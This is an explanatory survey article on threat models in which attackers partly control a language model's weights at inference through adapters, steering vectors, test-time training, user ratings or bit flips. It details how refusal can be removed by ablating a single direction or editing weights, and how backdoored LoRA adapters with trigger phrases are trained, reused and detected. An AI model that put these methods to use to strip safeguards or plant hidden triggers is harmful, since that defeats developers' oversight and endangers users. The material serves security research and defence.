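# Threat models that grant adversaries partial control over model weights at inference

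## What is partial control over a running model's weights?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights. An outsider has partial control over a running model's weights when they can influence some of those numbers, or the calculations made with them, while the model is answering users, without holding the whole model. They can do more than someone who only types messages, but less than someone who has downloaded the weights and can rewrite them at will. Most research on attacks concerns people who only type messages. Partial control matters more now because companies run models in ways that let customers, document writers and people who rate answers alter the computation.

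### Weights, activations and adapters

*California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Inference happens after training, when the finished model takes in text and produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

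Most weights are stored in large tables called matrices. At each layer, the model takes a list of numbers x that represents the text so far, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and passes on the result, h = Wx. These intermediate lists are called activations. They change with each input, while the weights are usually the same for every user. Serving software stores some results from earlier tokens in the KV cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

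Training changes the weights through gradient updates. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given piece of text, and the gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased. To reduce the loss, each update subtracts the gradient times a small step size from the weights. Because the gradient depends on the text, whoever writes the text influences the new weights, even if they never see them.

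Fine-tuning is further training on new and usually narrower data. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a second set of weights as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the original matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns, and learns only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The effective weight matrix is W₀ + BA, so the layer computes h = W₀x + BAx. B starts as all zeros, so the correction starts at zero and grows with training.

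In GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the layers are 12,288 numbers wide, so one full square matrix holds about 151 million weights, while a pair of rank-4 matrices holds fewer than 100,000. By adapting only two of the matrices in each layer, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. This smaller file is the adapter. An operator can add BA to W₀ once and serve the merged matrix, or keep the two separate and add their outputs at each request. Both give the same result, so an adapter effectively changes the weights even when the file of base weights is untouched.

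A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers v that the operator adds to the activations during inference, so that h becomes h + v. It is cruder than an adapter because v, unlike the adapter's contribution BAx, does not depend on the input. Adding the same v to a layer's output at every token has the same effect as changing that layer's bias. Biases, where a model has them, count among its weights, so a change to activations can be equivalent to a change to weights.

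### Reading and writing

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and when. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds the stage of learning at which the attack takes place. For example, an ordinary chatbot user who wants a refused answer might seek one forbidden response, know only what the chat window shows, be able only to send messages, and attack at any time after launch. Changing any of these four parts creates a different security problem, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

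The term "white-box" has helped people confuse what an attacker knows about a model with what the attacker can do to it. Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker with complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and "black-box" for one with none, with several grades in between. Their white-box attacker can compute gradients and work out the most damaging input, but can only attack by submitting that input. They mention attackers who flip bits in the weights or plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), but exclude them, arguing that an attacker without limits would trivially bypass any defence.

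That was a sensible limit for work that dealt mostly with doctored images, but it leaves out attackers who can change weights. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers as well, but this holds only if the attackers differ in knowledge alone. A defence that withstands someone who can see every weight may still fail against someone who can see none of them but can change a few.

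The attacker in *Invisible Hands* (2025) can change the victim model's weights but can't read them, and knows only the model's architecture, the public plan of its layers. They study another model with the same architecture to work out which bits matter, then flip the corresponding bits in the victim's weights. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker can read and write the weight file before deployment, but afterwards has no access and can't see the victim's queries, the outputs or the model's internal states.

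Recent papers use "white-box" for several of these positions. *Activation Surgery* (2026) applies it to an attacker who can read and overwrite activations during computation but does not change the parameters. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) define it as access to information such as parameters and gradients, but also apply it to an attacker who plants a backdoor during training. Planting a backdoor requires changing the model, which access to information alone does not allow. As they note, triggering the backdoor later takes only black-box access. The terms "read access" and "write access" avoid this confusion. California's law similarly lists unauthorised access to weights, modification of them and exfiltration of them separately, though it counts them as critical safety incidents only where death or bodily injury results.

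### The assumption of fixed weights

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that jailbreak methods use different search techniques but share the assumption that the weights stay frozen during inference and the attacker chooses only the input.

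Developers train refusal into the weights before release, and testers then look for prompts that defeat it. The test results help predict how the model will behave with later users because the weights are the same. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe that most risk evaluations still consist of designing inputs. They propose also testing models under changes to activations and weights, in part because real attackers get that kind of access when a developer publishes the weights, sells fine-tuning as a service or has its weights leaked.

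Changing the weights has become a routine part of running a model. Hu and colleagues noted in 2021 that operators could swap adapters on the fly on machines that already hold the base model. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes of storage with adapters and about 35 terabytes without. Serving software now has the feature built in. vLLM is an open-source program that runs language models, and its manual page *LoRA Adapters* explains how a request can name an adapter just as it would name a model. An optional setting lets the server load new adapters while it runs. With a further plug-in, if a request names an adapter the server does not have, the server looks for it on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and downloads it. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes how the company's Dynamo software can similarly load adapters from local files,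 cloud storage or Hugging Face without restarting.

The vLLM manual warns that loading adapters at run time carries security risks and should be done only in an isolated, fully trusted environment. Operators have to turn the setting on themselves, but they may do so without heeding the warning.

Other methods compute the weight change during inference. Test-time training applies a few gradient updates, usually on the current input or on related examples, and the model answers with the adjusted weights. When it trains on the current input, the user's text enters the loss. The related examples can come from retrieved documents. Test-time training is less common in deployed services than adapter loading. When Antonelli and colleagues wrote their paper, no provider offered a dedicated interface for it, so they used a commercial fine-tuning service instead.

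Many deployments still fit the old assumption that an outside attacker can only choose inputs. If a server loads one set of weights, accepts no adapters and never updates, an outsider can't change the weights without tampering with the weight file or the hardware.

### Persistence, scope and two kinds of attacker

Persistence is how long a change lasts, whether for one response, for one session, or until someone replaces the weights. Scope is how widely it applies, whether to the attacker's own session, one customer, or all users. The two vary separately. Standard test-time training discards the adjusted weights after each answer, so the change affects only one response and one user. An adapter that vLLM fetches to serve a single request has long persistence because it stays available on the server afterwards, but its scope is narrow because it affects only requests that name it.

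Reusing an adapter's name can widen the scope. vLLM also lets an operator replace an adapter with a new version under the same name without interrupting service. This suits reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and training keeps producing new versions. Everyone who calls that name then gets the new weights, and nothing changes on their side to alert them. The scope is widest where providers train a shared model on user ratings, the case that *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines, because one person's ratings then affect weights that serve everybody.

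How much persistence and scope an attacker needs depends on their goal. Some attackers are users who want output that the provider forbids, a goal that NIST calls misuse enablement. A change confined to their own session is enough for them, and they will upload any file and send any text that helps. Other attackers want to harm the people who use the model by feeding them false answers, extracting their data or making the service fail. These attackers have to get their change into someone else's session, and they usually need it to go unnoticed there, since a customer who found it would remove it.

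A safeguard that works well against one of these people can therefore be useless against the other. For example, discarding the adjusted weights after each response protects the next user but does not hinder a user who wanted only that one response.

### A running example

Suppose a company hosts an assistant for other businesses. Customers can load their own LoRA adapters. The company uses steering vectors to adjust the assistant's tone or caution, and customers can supply their own vectors too. Before it answers, the assistant retrieves documents from the web and from shared folders, and for some tasks it runs a short round of test-time training on them. Users rate the answers, and the company occasionally trains the shared model on the ratings. This example combines features from serving software and research, and does not describe any one product.

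| Part of the assistant | Outsider who can touch it | What that outsider supplies | Persistence and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | The customer who uploads one, or the stranger who published it | The matrices B and A | Until someone unloads or replaces the adapter; all requests that name it |
| Steering vectors | The customer who supplies one, or whoever wrote the vector or the example texts behind it | Numbers that the company adds to activations | As long as the setting stays on; that customer's users |
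| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit a page or file that the assistant retrieves | Text, which becomes training data when the company trains on it | One response, if the company then restores the weights; the user who asked |
| Ratings | Anyone with an account | Prompts, and verdicts on the answers | From the next training round until a later one undoes the change; all users |

These outsiders differ greatly in how directly they can influence the weights. Someone who makes an adapter chooses its weights directly. Someone who writes a web page chooses only the words, and has to guess which questions will bring the page up. A user who rates answers has even less control. *LLM Hypnosis* describes such a user as controlling their prompts and a score, but not directly controlling the model's outputs or the training machinery. Yet in this example, rating answers is the only one of the four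 routes that changes weights shared by every customer.

Two more outsiders can reach the base model. One is anyone positioned between the original developer and the company's copy of the file. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* lists a malicious maintainer, someone who hijacks a publishing account and someone who intercepts the download. The other is an attacker who can disturb the hardware the model runs on, as in *Invisible Hands*. Neither needs an account with the company or has to send the assistant a message.

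## How can degrees of control be ordered?

One way to rank attackers is by the set of changes each can make to the weights, the activations or the input. Attacker A is at least as powerful as attacker B if A can make every change that B can. For example, someone who can edit every weight is at least as powerful as someone who can edit only ten of them.

Existing classifications tend to sort attackers by where they intervene. Che and colleagues separate attacks on inputs, on activations and on weights. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that run on phones, distinguishes input-level, model-level and execution-level adversaries. Its model-level category includes both attackers who copy the stored model file and attackers who alter it. These schemes help decide where to put a defence, but they don't measure how much an attacker can change there, so someone who flips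 a single bit in the weights falls into the same class as someone who replaces all of them.

### Counting what each attacker chooses

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. Models often store each weight in 16 bits, in which case W takes up 268,435,456 bits. An attacker with full write access can set all of them.

An attacker who can only send input changes none of the entries in a layer's 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W. One who supplies a steering vector doesn't change W either, but chooses 4,096 numbers that are added to the layer's output. The maker of a rank-16 adapter chooses 131,072 numbers, 65,536 in each of the matrices B and A, which is 0.78% of the number of entries in W. Adding the product BA to W can still change every entry, but the maker can't choose those changes independently, because every row of BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows.

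Someone who supplies training text affects the weights only through the gradients that text produces. For a layer that computes h = Wx, each token contributes one term gxᵀ to the gradient, where x is the layer's input at that token and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. A plain gradient step subtracts the sum of these terms, scaled by the step size, from W. This person picks the tokens, but the model's current weights determine which g and x those tokens produce.

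A user who supplies rewards has even less control, because the model writes the answers. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to the reward the user gives it.

An attacker who disturbs the hardware might flip 25 bits. These flips could change any of the nearly 17 million weights, but at most 25 of them.

One can compare control over numbers, tokens, votes and bits by counting the yes-or-no choices needed to specify each attack. Picking one position among 268,435,456 bits takes 28 choices, since 2²⁸ = 268,435,456. Picking 25 positions takes about 616, fewer than 25 × 28 = 700, because their order doesn't matter. Picking a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17.

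| Attacker | What they choose | Yes-or-no choices | What can happen to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | A prompt of 1,000 tokens | About 17,000 | Nothing |
| Steering vector | 4,096 numbers | 65,536 | Nothing, but the layer's output shifts |
| Rank-16 adapter | 131,072 numbers | About 2.1 million | Every entry can change, in a pattern of rank 16 or less |
| Supplied text | 1,000 tokens of training text | About 17,000 | Every entry can change, but only along gradients that the text produces |
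| Reward | 1,000 up-or-down votes, and the prompts | 1,000, plus the prompts | Every entry can change, towards or away from the model's own answers |
| Bit flips | 25 positions | About 616 | At most 25 entries change |
| Full write access | 16,777,216 numbers | About 268 million | Anything |

These totals limit how many versions of W an attacker can produce, but they don't measure how harmful the worst version is, because a short specification can describe a very damaging change. For instance, a single list of 4,096 numbers is enough to specify an edit that stops a model from refusing harmful requests.

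### Why the order is only partial

A rank-16 adapter can alter all 16,777,216 entries at once, which 25 bit flips can't do. But if the 25 flips land in 25 different rows and 25 different columns, the resulting change has rank 25, meaning that it takes at least 25 separate rows to generate it. The adapter can't produce a change of rank higher than 16, so neither attacker's set of possible changes contains the other's. The sets do overlap, because flipping 16 or fewer bits produces a change of rank 16 or less, which an adapter could reproduce apart from rounding. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked, as this one does, is called a partial order.

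Steering vectors and adapters are another such pair. Only the adapter's contribution varies with the input, so in general neither can replace the other. Letting the steering depend on the input narrows the gap. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) shows that small changes to activations and small changes to weights affect a layer's output in nearly the same way. Its form of steering, which acts at the end of each block of the model, came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, averaged over tasks and models, while training only 0.04% as many parameters.

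They also prove that neither method can fully replace the other. A block takes an input x, computes features F(x), and outputs x + WF(x). Fine-tuning W reweights the features but leaves x unchanged. Steering the output changes x and the features together. Adjusting each separately requires both methods, and in their experiments using both beat using either alone by up to 3.8%.

Supplied text and rewards are also incomparable. A negative score pushes the model away from an answer, which ordinary training on supplied text can't do directly. But supplied text can contain sentences the model would never have written, while a rater can only reward answers the model produces.

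Someone with full write access to the weight file before release may still have no way to send the model a message afterwards, which any ordinary user can do. A threat model therefore has to list access to the input separately from access to the weights.

Some pairs of attackers can be ordered by the changes they can make to the weights. An attacker who can add a rank-16 adapter can make any change that a rank-4 adapter allows, and one with full write access to W can make any change that an adapter, a gradient step or a flipped bit could. A defence that withstands every change the more powerful attacker can make therefore also withstands the less powerful one. This inference fails when each attacker can make changes that the other can't, so researchers have to measure how success at one attack relates to success at another, as Che and colleagues do.

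### Other axes

Two attackers who can bring about the same change may differ in directness, which is whether they write a value themselves or cause someone else's process to compute it. For example, a customer can upload a harmful steering vector, or publish example texts from which the victim will compute one, as in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026).

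Precision is how closely the actual change to the weights matches the one the attacker wanted. Someone who makes an adapter gets exactly the matrices they wrote, but someone whose web page the company trains on gets a gradient step that depends on the current weights, the step size and whatever else the company trains on at the same time. An imprecise attacker can sometimes compensate by trying again, so the number of attempts the system allows also matters.

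An attacker's knowledge varies separately from their write access, but some kinds of writing depend on that knowledge. The attacker in *Activation Surgery* must read the activations produced by a harmless version of the prompt to know what to write, while a user who rates answers needs to see only the answers.

The last two axes are persistence and scope. Attackers are easy to rank on any single axis, but one rarely ranks above another on all of them. In the hosted assistant, the customer who uploads an adapter has more direct and precise control than the user who rates answers, but less scope. Adding another axis can't rank a pair that the existing axes leave unranked, and it may leave more pairs unranked.

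### Steering as a change of bias

Adding a steering vector v at every token, with strength m, acts as a change to a layer's bias b, so a layer that computes Wx + b instead computes Wx + (b + mv). In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this to write three methods as a single formula, (W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb). Fine-tuning can change both W and b, a standard adapter changes only W, and a steering vector changes only b.

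They then increased the strength of each kind of change in two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the resulting curves had similar shapes. The model's preference for the target concept rose roughly linearly at first, then levelled off. Its ability to give a coherent, relevant answer was highest near zero strength and declined from there. This suggests that attackers using any of these methods face a similar trade-off, since a stronger change also makes the model noticeably worse.

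The equivalence holds only if the layer has a bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn et al., 2025) notes that newer model families such as Gemma and Llama have dropped biases. In these models, an attacker who can edit only the existing weights has no ready place to store v, although one who can also change the code could add a bias.

### The refusal direction

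Refusal is the best-known case of the same change taking two forms. Most chat models keep a running total of activations, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied this stream in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

The refusal direction r is computed for each model from its activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gives a candidate vector at every layer for each of several token positions just after the instruction. The candidate that worked best for turning refusal off and on in a validation test, scaled to length one, is r.

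To remove it, they replaced every activation x in the residual stream with x − r(rᵀx). The number rᵀx measures how far x points along r, so the subtraction leaves nothing in that direction. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, the share of harmful requests answered with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the unscaled vector instead made models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

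An attacker can get the same result by editing weights. Suppose that a matrix W receives an input t and adds Wt to the residual stream x. Removing r from the new total gives

(I − rrᵀ)(x + Wt) = (I − rrᵀ)x + (I − rrᵀ)Wt,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. If earlier steps have already removed r from x, then (I − rrᵀ)x is just x. The total is therefore x + W′t, with W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W. Anyone who replaces W with W′ can skip the subtraction during inference. For the two to match exactly, the edit has to cover every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding matrix that turns tokens into activations, as well as any biases added there.

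The edit subtracts r(rᵀW) from W. The subtracted term is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and a rank-1 adapter could hold it for any single matrix. However, adapters often cover only some of the matrices that an exact match requires. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes the activation and weight versions as mathematically identical in effect but as different threat models, because the first requires altering activations while the model runs and the second is a persistent change to the weights.

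Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a model with 70 billion weights costs less than $5 in computing. The edit needs no examples of harmful answers. It had little effect on most tests of general ability, but every model scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

The edit's success rate depends on the model and its instructions. On 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, the edit succeeded 79.2% of the time for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, it succeeded 22.6% of the time with the developer's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, and 79.9% without it. With the system prompt in place, an automated search for a separate adversarial text for each request did better, succeeding 34.5% of the time. When an adversary can make a wider set of changes, the best possible attack is always at least as good, but no one may have found it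 yet.

Later work suggests that refusal is more complex than a single direction. *WRDO* (2026) treats the single-direction account as a first approximation. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites evidence that refusal may span several dimensions and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Removing the direction can also break a model, because later layers may not be able to use the altered activations. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense.

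The algebra holds for any direction r, whatever it represents. Removing k perpendicular directions is also a weight edit, of rank k. However, the algebra requires applying the same operation at every token. *Activation Surgery* instead copies in values that differ from prompt to prompt, and only at the prompt's last token, which doesn't generally reduce to a fixed weight edit.

### A prompt as a weight update

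A similar equivalence links prompts to weights. Each block of a transformer, the design behind most language models, has an attention layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small neural network that processes each token separately. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that any part of the prompt has the same effect on such a block as a change to W, the first weight matrix of the small network.

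Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token when that part of the prompt is missing, and a + d its output when it is present. Define

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² = aᵀa is the squared length of a. Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d). The block with altered weights, run without the text, passes on exactly the same numbers as the original block run with it. ΔW has rank one, and it is the smallest change to W that achieves this match, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

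The theorem requires that a is not zero and that W acts directly on the attention layer's output. This version leaves out the skip connection, which in real blocks also carries the attention output around the small network. Including it requires adding d to the network's final bias as well. In a stack of blocks, each block needs its own changes. The most important restriction is that a and d depend on the current token, so each token of an answer needs a new ΔW. Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never performs this calculation, which is a different way to get the same output.

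They checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theorem to every token position and to a more realistic block, though only for one step of generation. Goldwaser and colleagues extended it to blocks without biases by changing two weight matrices and a scaling vector. Their formula divides by the components of the network's output, so none of these may be zero, and it becomes unstable at low numerical precision. After they corrected for this and recomputed the changes for each token, altered Gemma 3 models that received no prompt closely matched the originals that did.

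### Are prompts weight control, then?

If every prompt amounts to a weight update, every user has some control over the weights, and it seems pointless to separate attackers who only send input from those who can do more. There is also evidence that prompts can imitate particular weight edits. Arditi and colleagues found a meaningless string of text that, when appended to harmful requests, suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B to about the level seen for harmless requests. For those requests, the string had roughly the same effect as editing the weights to suppress that direction.

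Although the theorem turns any prompt into weight changes, it doesn't turn an arbitrary weight change into a prompt. The change that a prompt induces always has the form (Wd)aᵀ/‖a‖², where d must be a shift that the attention layer can produce from actual tokens. The attacker can't choose d freely or hold ΔW fixed from one token to the next. An adapter's maker, by contrast, chooses one product BA, which applies to every token of every prompt that uses the adapter.

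*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a fixed weight change can imitate a prompt. The researchers ran a small Gemma 3 model with an instruction, computed the implied weight change for many tokens, and fitted one change to all of them. They then compared the altered model without the instruction to the original model with it. Both scored 100% on adding and multiplying numbers, but the altered model scored 92.7% against 97.4% on translating French words and 47.6% against 79.0% on naming a country's capital. When the researchers stored 32 made-up facts this way, accuracy was 91% against 100%, and it dropped much further when they rephrased the questions. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the fitting method, since other ways of changing the weights might do better. Still, the results support the view that a prompt and a fixed weight change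 are different kinds of control with a large overlap.

Prompts and weight edits usually also differ in persistence and scope. The effect of a prompt ends when the text leaves the context, and it reaches only the people whose conversations include that text. A malicious page in a shared folder can be an exception if the assistant retrieves it for many users over several months. Even then, the text has to be in the context every time, where a filter or a person can read it, and deleting the page undoes the effect. Edited weights act without any text in the conversation that would reveal the edit.

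Test-time training on a retrieved page is a borderline case. If the assistant restores its weights after answering, the change has the same persistence and scope as a prompt. But it can affect more of the answer than a prompt can, because the gradient step changes the weights used to compute every token, including tokens for which the attention layer would have ignored the page.

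## What can a malicious adapter do?

How someone uses a malicious adapter depends on whom they need to deceive. A customer who wants forbidden answers can upload an adapter that stops the model from refusing, and only has to deceive the company running the model. Someone who publishes an adapter for strangers also has to make it useful and hide the harm from them.

An adapter can easily remove a model's refusals. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The share of harmful requests that the model answered without a recognisable refusal rose from 2.69% to 60.58%. A company that tested each uploaded adapter with a few dozen harmful prompts would notice a change that large, so a careful attacker makes the harmful behaviour depend on a trigger or divides it among several adapters.

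### How adapters reach a running model

Lelle (2026) writes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of community adapters, which users often deploy after a quick check at most. Some have faults that a simple check would catch. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon found adapters made for a different version of the base model, with no warning, and others whose weights change almost nothing.

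Customers of a hosted service upload the same kind of file, and the company knows no more about how they trained it. A hypernetwork can also generate an adapter from a document, which gives the document's author some influence over the adapter.

Some servers fetch adapters while they run. In vLLM, this requires turning on an optional setting. *Lora Dynamic Loading*, a guide for the vLLM server manager AIBrix, lists turning it on as a prerequisite, and Unsloth's *LoRA Hot Swapping Guide* makes it the first step.

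An earlier version of vLLM's manual called the setting risky in production because users might take part in managing adapters. vLLM's *Security* page now goes further, calling run-time loading "not a secure operation" and advising operators to restrict it to trusted administrators.

vLLM requires the same access key for chat requests and for loading adapters, so a company that gives customers this key also lets them load adapters if adapter loading is enabled. A separate function that updates the model's own weights requires no key. vLLM's developers therefore recommend putting a proxy in front of the server that forwards only the kinds of requests users are meant to make.

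Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) demonstrates an attack by this route, using a backdoored adapter served with vLLM on a single consumer graphics card. The data were invented, and the tool meant to steal them only wrote to a local file. Red Hat sells the products it recommends as protection. The demonstration makes the route plausible but isn't evidence that anyone has used it.

### Why a low-rank change is enough

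A backdoor has to detect the trigger and then change the output. A rank-one matrix can do both. Suppose a layer's input x has a large component along some direction t when the trigger is present, and almost none otherwise. Let u be the change that the attacker wants in the layer's output. Adding the matrix utᵀ to W contributes

(utᵀ)x = u(tᵀx).

An adapter can add a backdoor to a layer by adding the matrix utᵀ to its weights, which shifts the layer's output for an input x by (tᵀx)u. Without the trigger, tᵀx is close to zero and the layer behaves normally. If the trigger raises tᵀx to 5, the output shifts by 5u. In an adapter that adds the product BA to the weights, tᵀ can be one row of A and u one column of B. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the backdoor takes up 8,192 numbers, and a rank-16 adapter has 15 more rows of A and columns of B for its advertised task.

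In real backdoors, activations rarely separate this cleanly, and training has to find the directions. Lelle compared adapters of different ranks, each trained with 25 poisoned examples. The backdoor worked 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95% to 97%. A lower rank can therefore weaken a backdoor, but an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal one at any of these ranks.

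### A backdoor from two dozen examples

Lelle's adapters turn a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a filter that labels each prompt as harmless or as an injection (text that tries to hijack a model). Lelle added copies of known injections to the 546 clean training examples, each with a trigger phrase in front and the label "harmless". The trigger cited one section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. An attacker who knows such a trigger can get any injection past the filter.

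| Poisoned examples added | Backdoor success, 1.5B model | Backdoor success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures average three training runs and others come from one. On the smaller model, the attack's success rate first passed 90% at 23 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set. The larger, more capable base model needed fewer examples, so it was easier to attack.

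Results varied most between runs when the number of poisoned examples was just short of what the attack needed. With 22 examples on the smaller model, success averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With five examples on the larger model, success ranged from 3% to 58%. Lelle attributes the variation mainly to which injections were chosen for poisoning. But each run's random seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

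The backdoor also responded to phrases that were never in the training data. With 50 poisoned training examples, citations of other RFCs triggered it 96% of the time, and RFC citations without a section number did so 90% of the time. Citations of other technical standards, written in the same form, triggered it 17% of the time. The model had learned to react mostly to the term "RFC" and much less to the general pattern of a numbered citation.

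Models can learn different things from the same trigger. Llama 3.2 1B reacted to the trigger's first word, "per". Any phrase that began with "per" set off the backdoor about 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other phrases. A longer trigger, which claimed an administrator's permission in common English words, worked 79% of the time on average after 25 poisoned examples, and the backdoor did not generalize to other kinds of phrase. Defenders can't predict from the trigger alone which inputs will set off a backdoor, and they usually don't know the trigger either.

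### Poisoning an adapter that already exists

Lelle's attacker trains an adapter from scratch and has to persuade people to use it. It may be easier to copy a popular adapter, add a backdoor and publish the result, but most publishers don't share their training data, which makes this harder. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) get around this in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* by using the adapter itself as a source of data.

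Attackers who lack an adapter's training set can build a substitute for it. They have a language model write inputs that suit the adapter's advertised task, and record the adapted model's answers. They then vary the inputs, keep those that activate parts of the adapter that earlier inputs did not, and stop when new inputs activate no further parts. For a layer with input x and adapter matrices B and A of rank r, these parts are the r entries of the vector Ax. The attackers then heavily poison the substitute data and train a second adapter on it.

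On its own, the second adapter would be easy to notice, because it is so heavily poisoned that it misbehaves even without the trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore merge it with the original. They estimate how much each entry of Ax matters to normal behaviour, keep the original weights for the entries that matter most, and mix in more of the poisoned weights elsewhere. They can make the backdoor stronger or stealthier by changing the proportions, without retraining.

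The attack was tested on six public adapters, including one that answers medical questions and one that masks personal information. It worked about as often as earlier attacks, and on four of the adapters the backdoor fired without its trigger 50% to 70% less often. Withholding the training data therefore does little to protect a published adapter from tampering.

An attacker can also train a backdoor adapter once and reuse it. *LoRATK* reports that such an adapter can be merged with many useful adapters without further training, and that the merged adapters keep both the backdoor and the useful skill. *JailbreakLoRA* (Wei et al., 2026) uses a trigger to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, which makes it more likely to comply with a harmful request. Adapters can also backdoor image generators. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MasqLoRA, which makes a text-to-image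 model draw a picture of the attacker's choosing when a trigger word appears in the prompt, with a 99.8% success rate.

### Finding a poisoned adapter

A signature on an adapter file would confirm who published it, but not how they trained it. A company can inspect the adapter itself by running it on test inputs or examining its weights. Lelle tried both methods on 34 adapters for the smaller Qwen model, 30 of them poisoned and only four clean.

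The behavioural test puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and counts how often the adapter classifies the result as harmless. The test flags an adapter if one phrase produces that result far more often than the rest, or if the average rate across phrases is too high. When the list included RFC citations, the test caught all 30 poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones, even if the exact trigger was not on the list. When Lelle removed every RFC citation, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the measure. The adapters it missed had weaker backdoors, trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

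The list of phrases therefore has to include something close to the trigger, at least for weak backdoors. The tester also has to know what misbehaviour to count. With only two labels, the wrong label is an obvious choice, but an adapter that generates free text could misbehave in many different ways.

Examining the weights avoids both problems. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, Lelle computed the typical size of an entry in the change, BA. This is ‖BA‖/√(mn), where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and the matrix has m rows and n columns. These sizes varied more from matrix to matrix in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one. The calculation takes less than a second.

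But the highest clean score, 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, was only just below the lowest poisoned score, 1.062 × 10⁻⁴. Lelle also chose this measure from 19 candidates using the same 34 adapters. It did much worse on the 7B model, with an AUC of 0.65. The AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The behavioural test's threshold did carry over to the 7B model.

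In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) report 100% accuracy on three model families. They trained a detector for each family on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. Each detector uses 20 measurements from the four attention matrices of one layer. Several of these depend on singular values, the sizes of the rank-one pieces that add up to the weight change BA. They reason that a simple backdoor puts more of the change into a single large piece.

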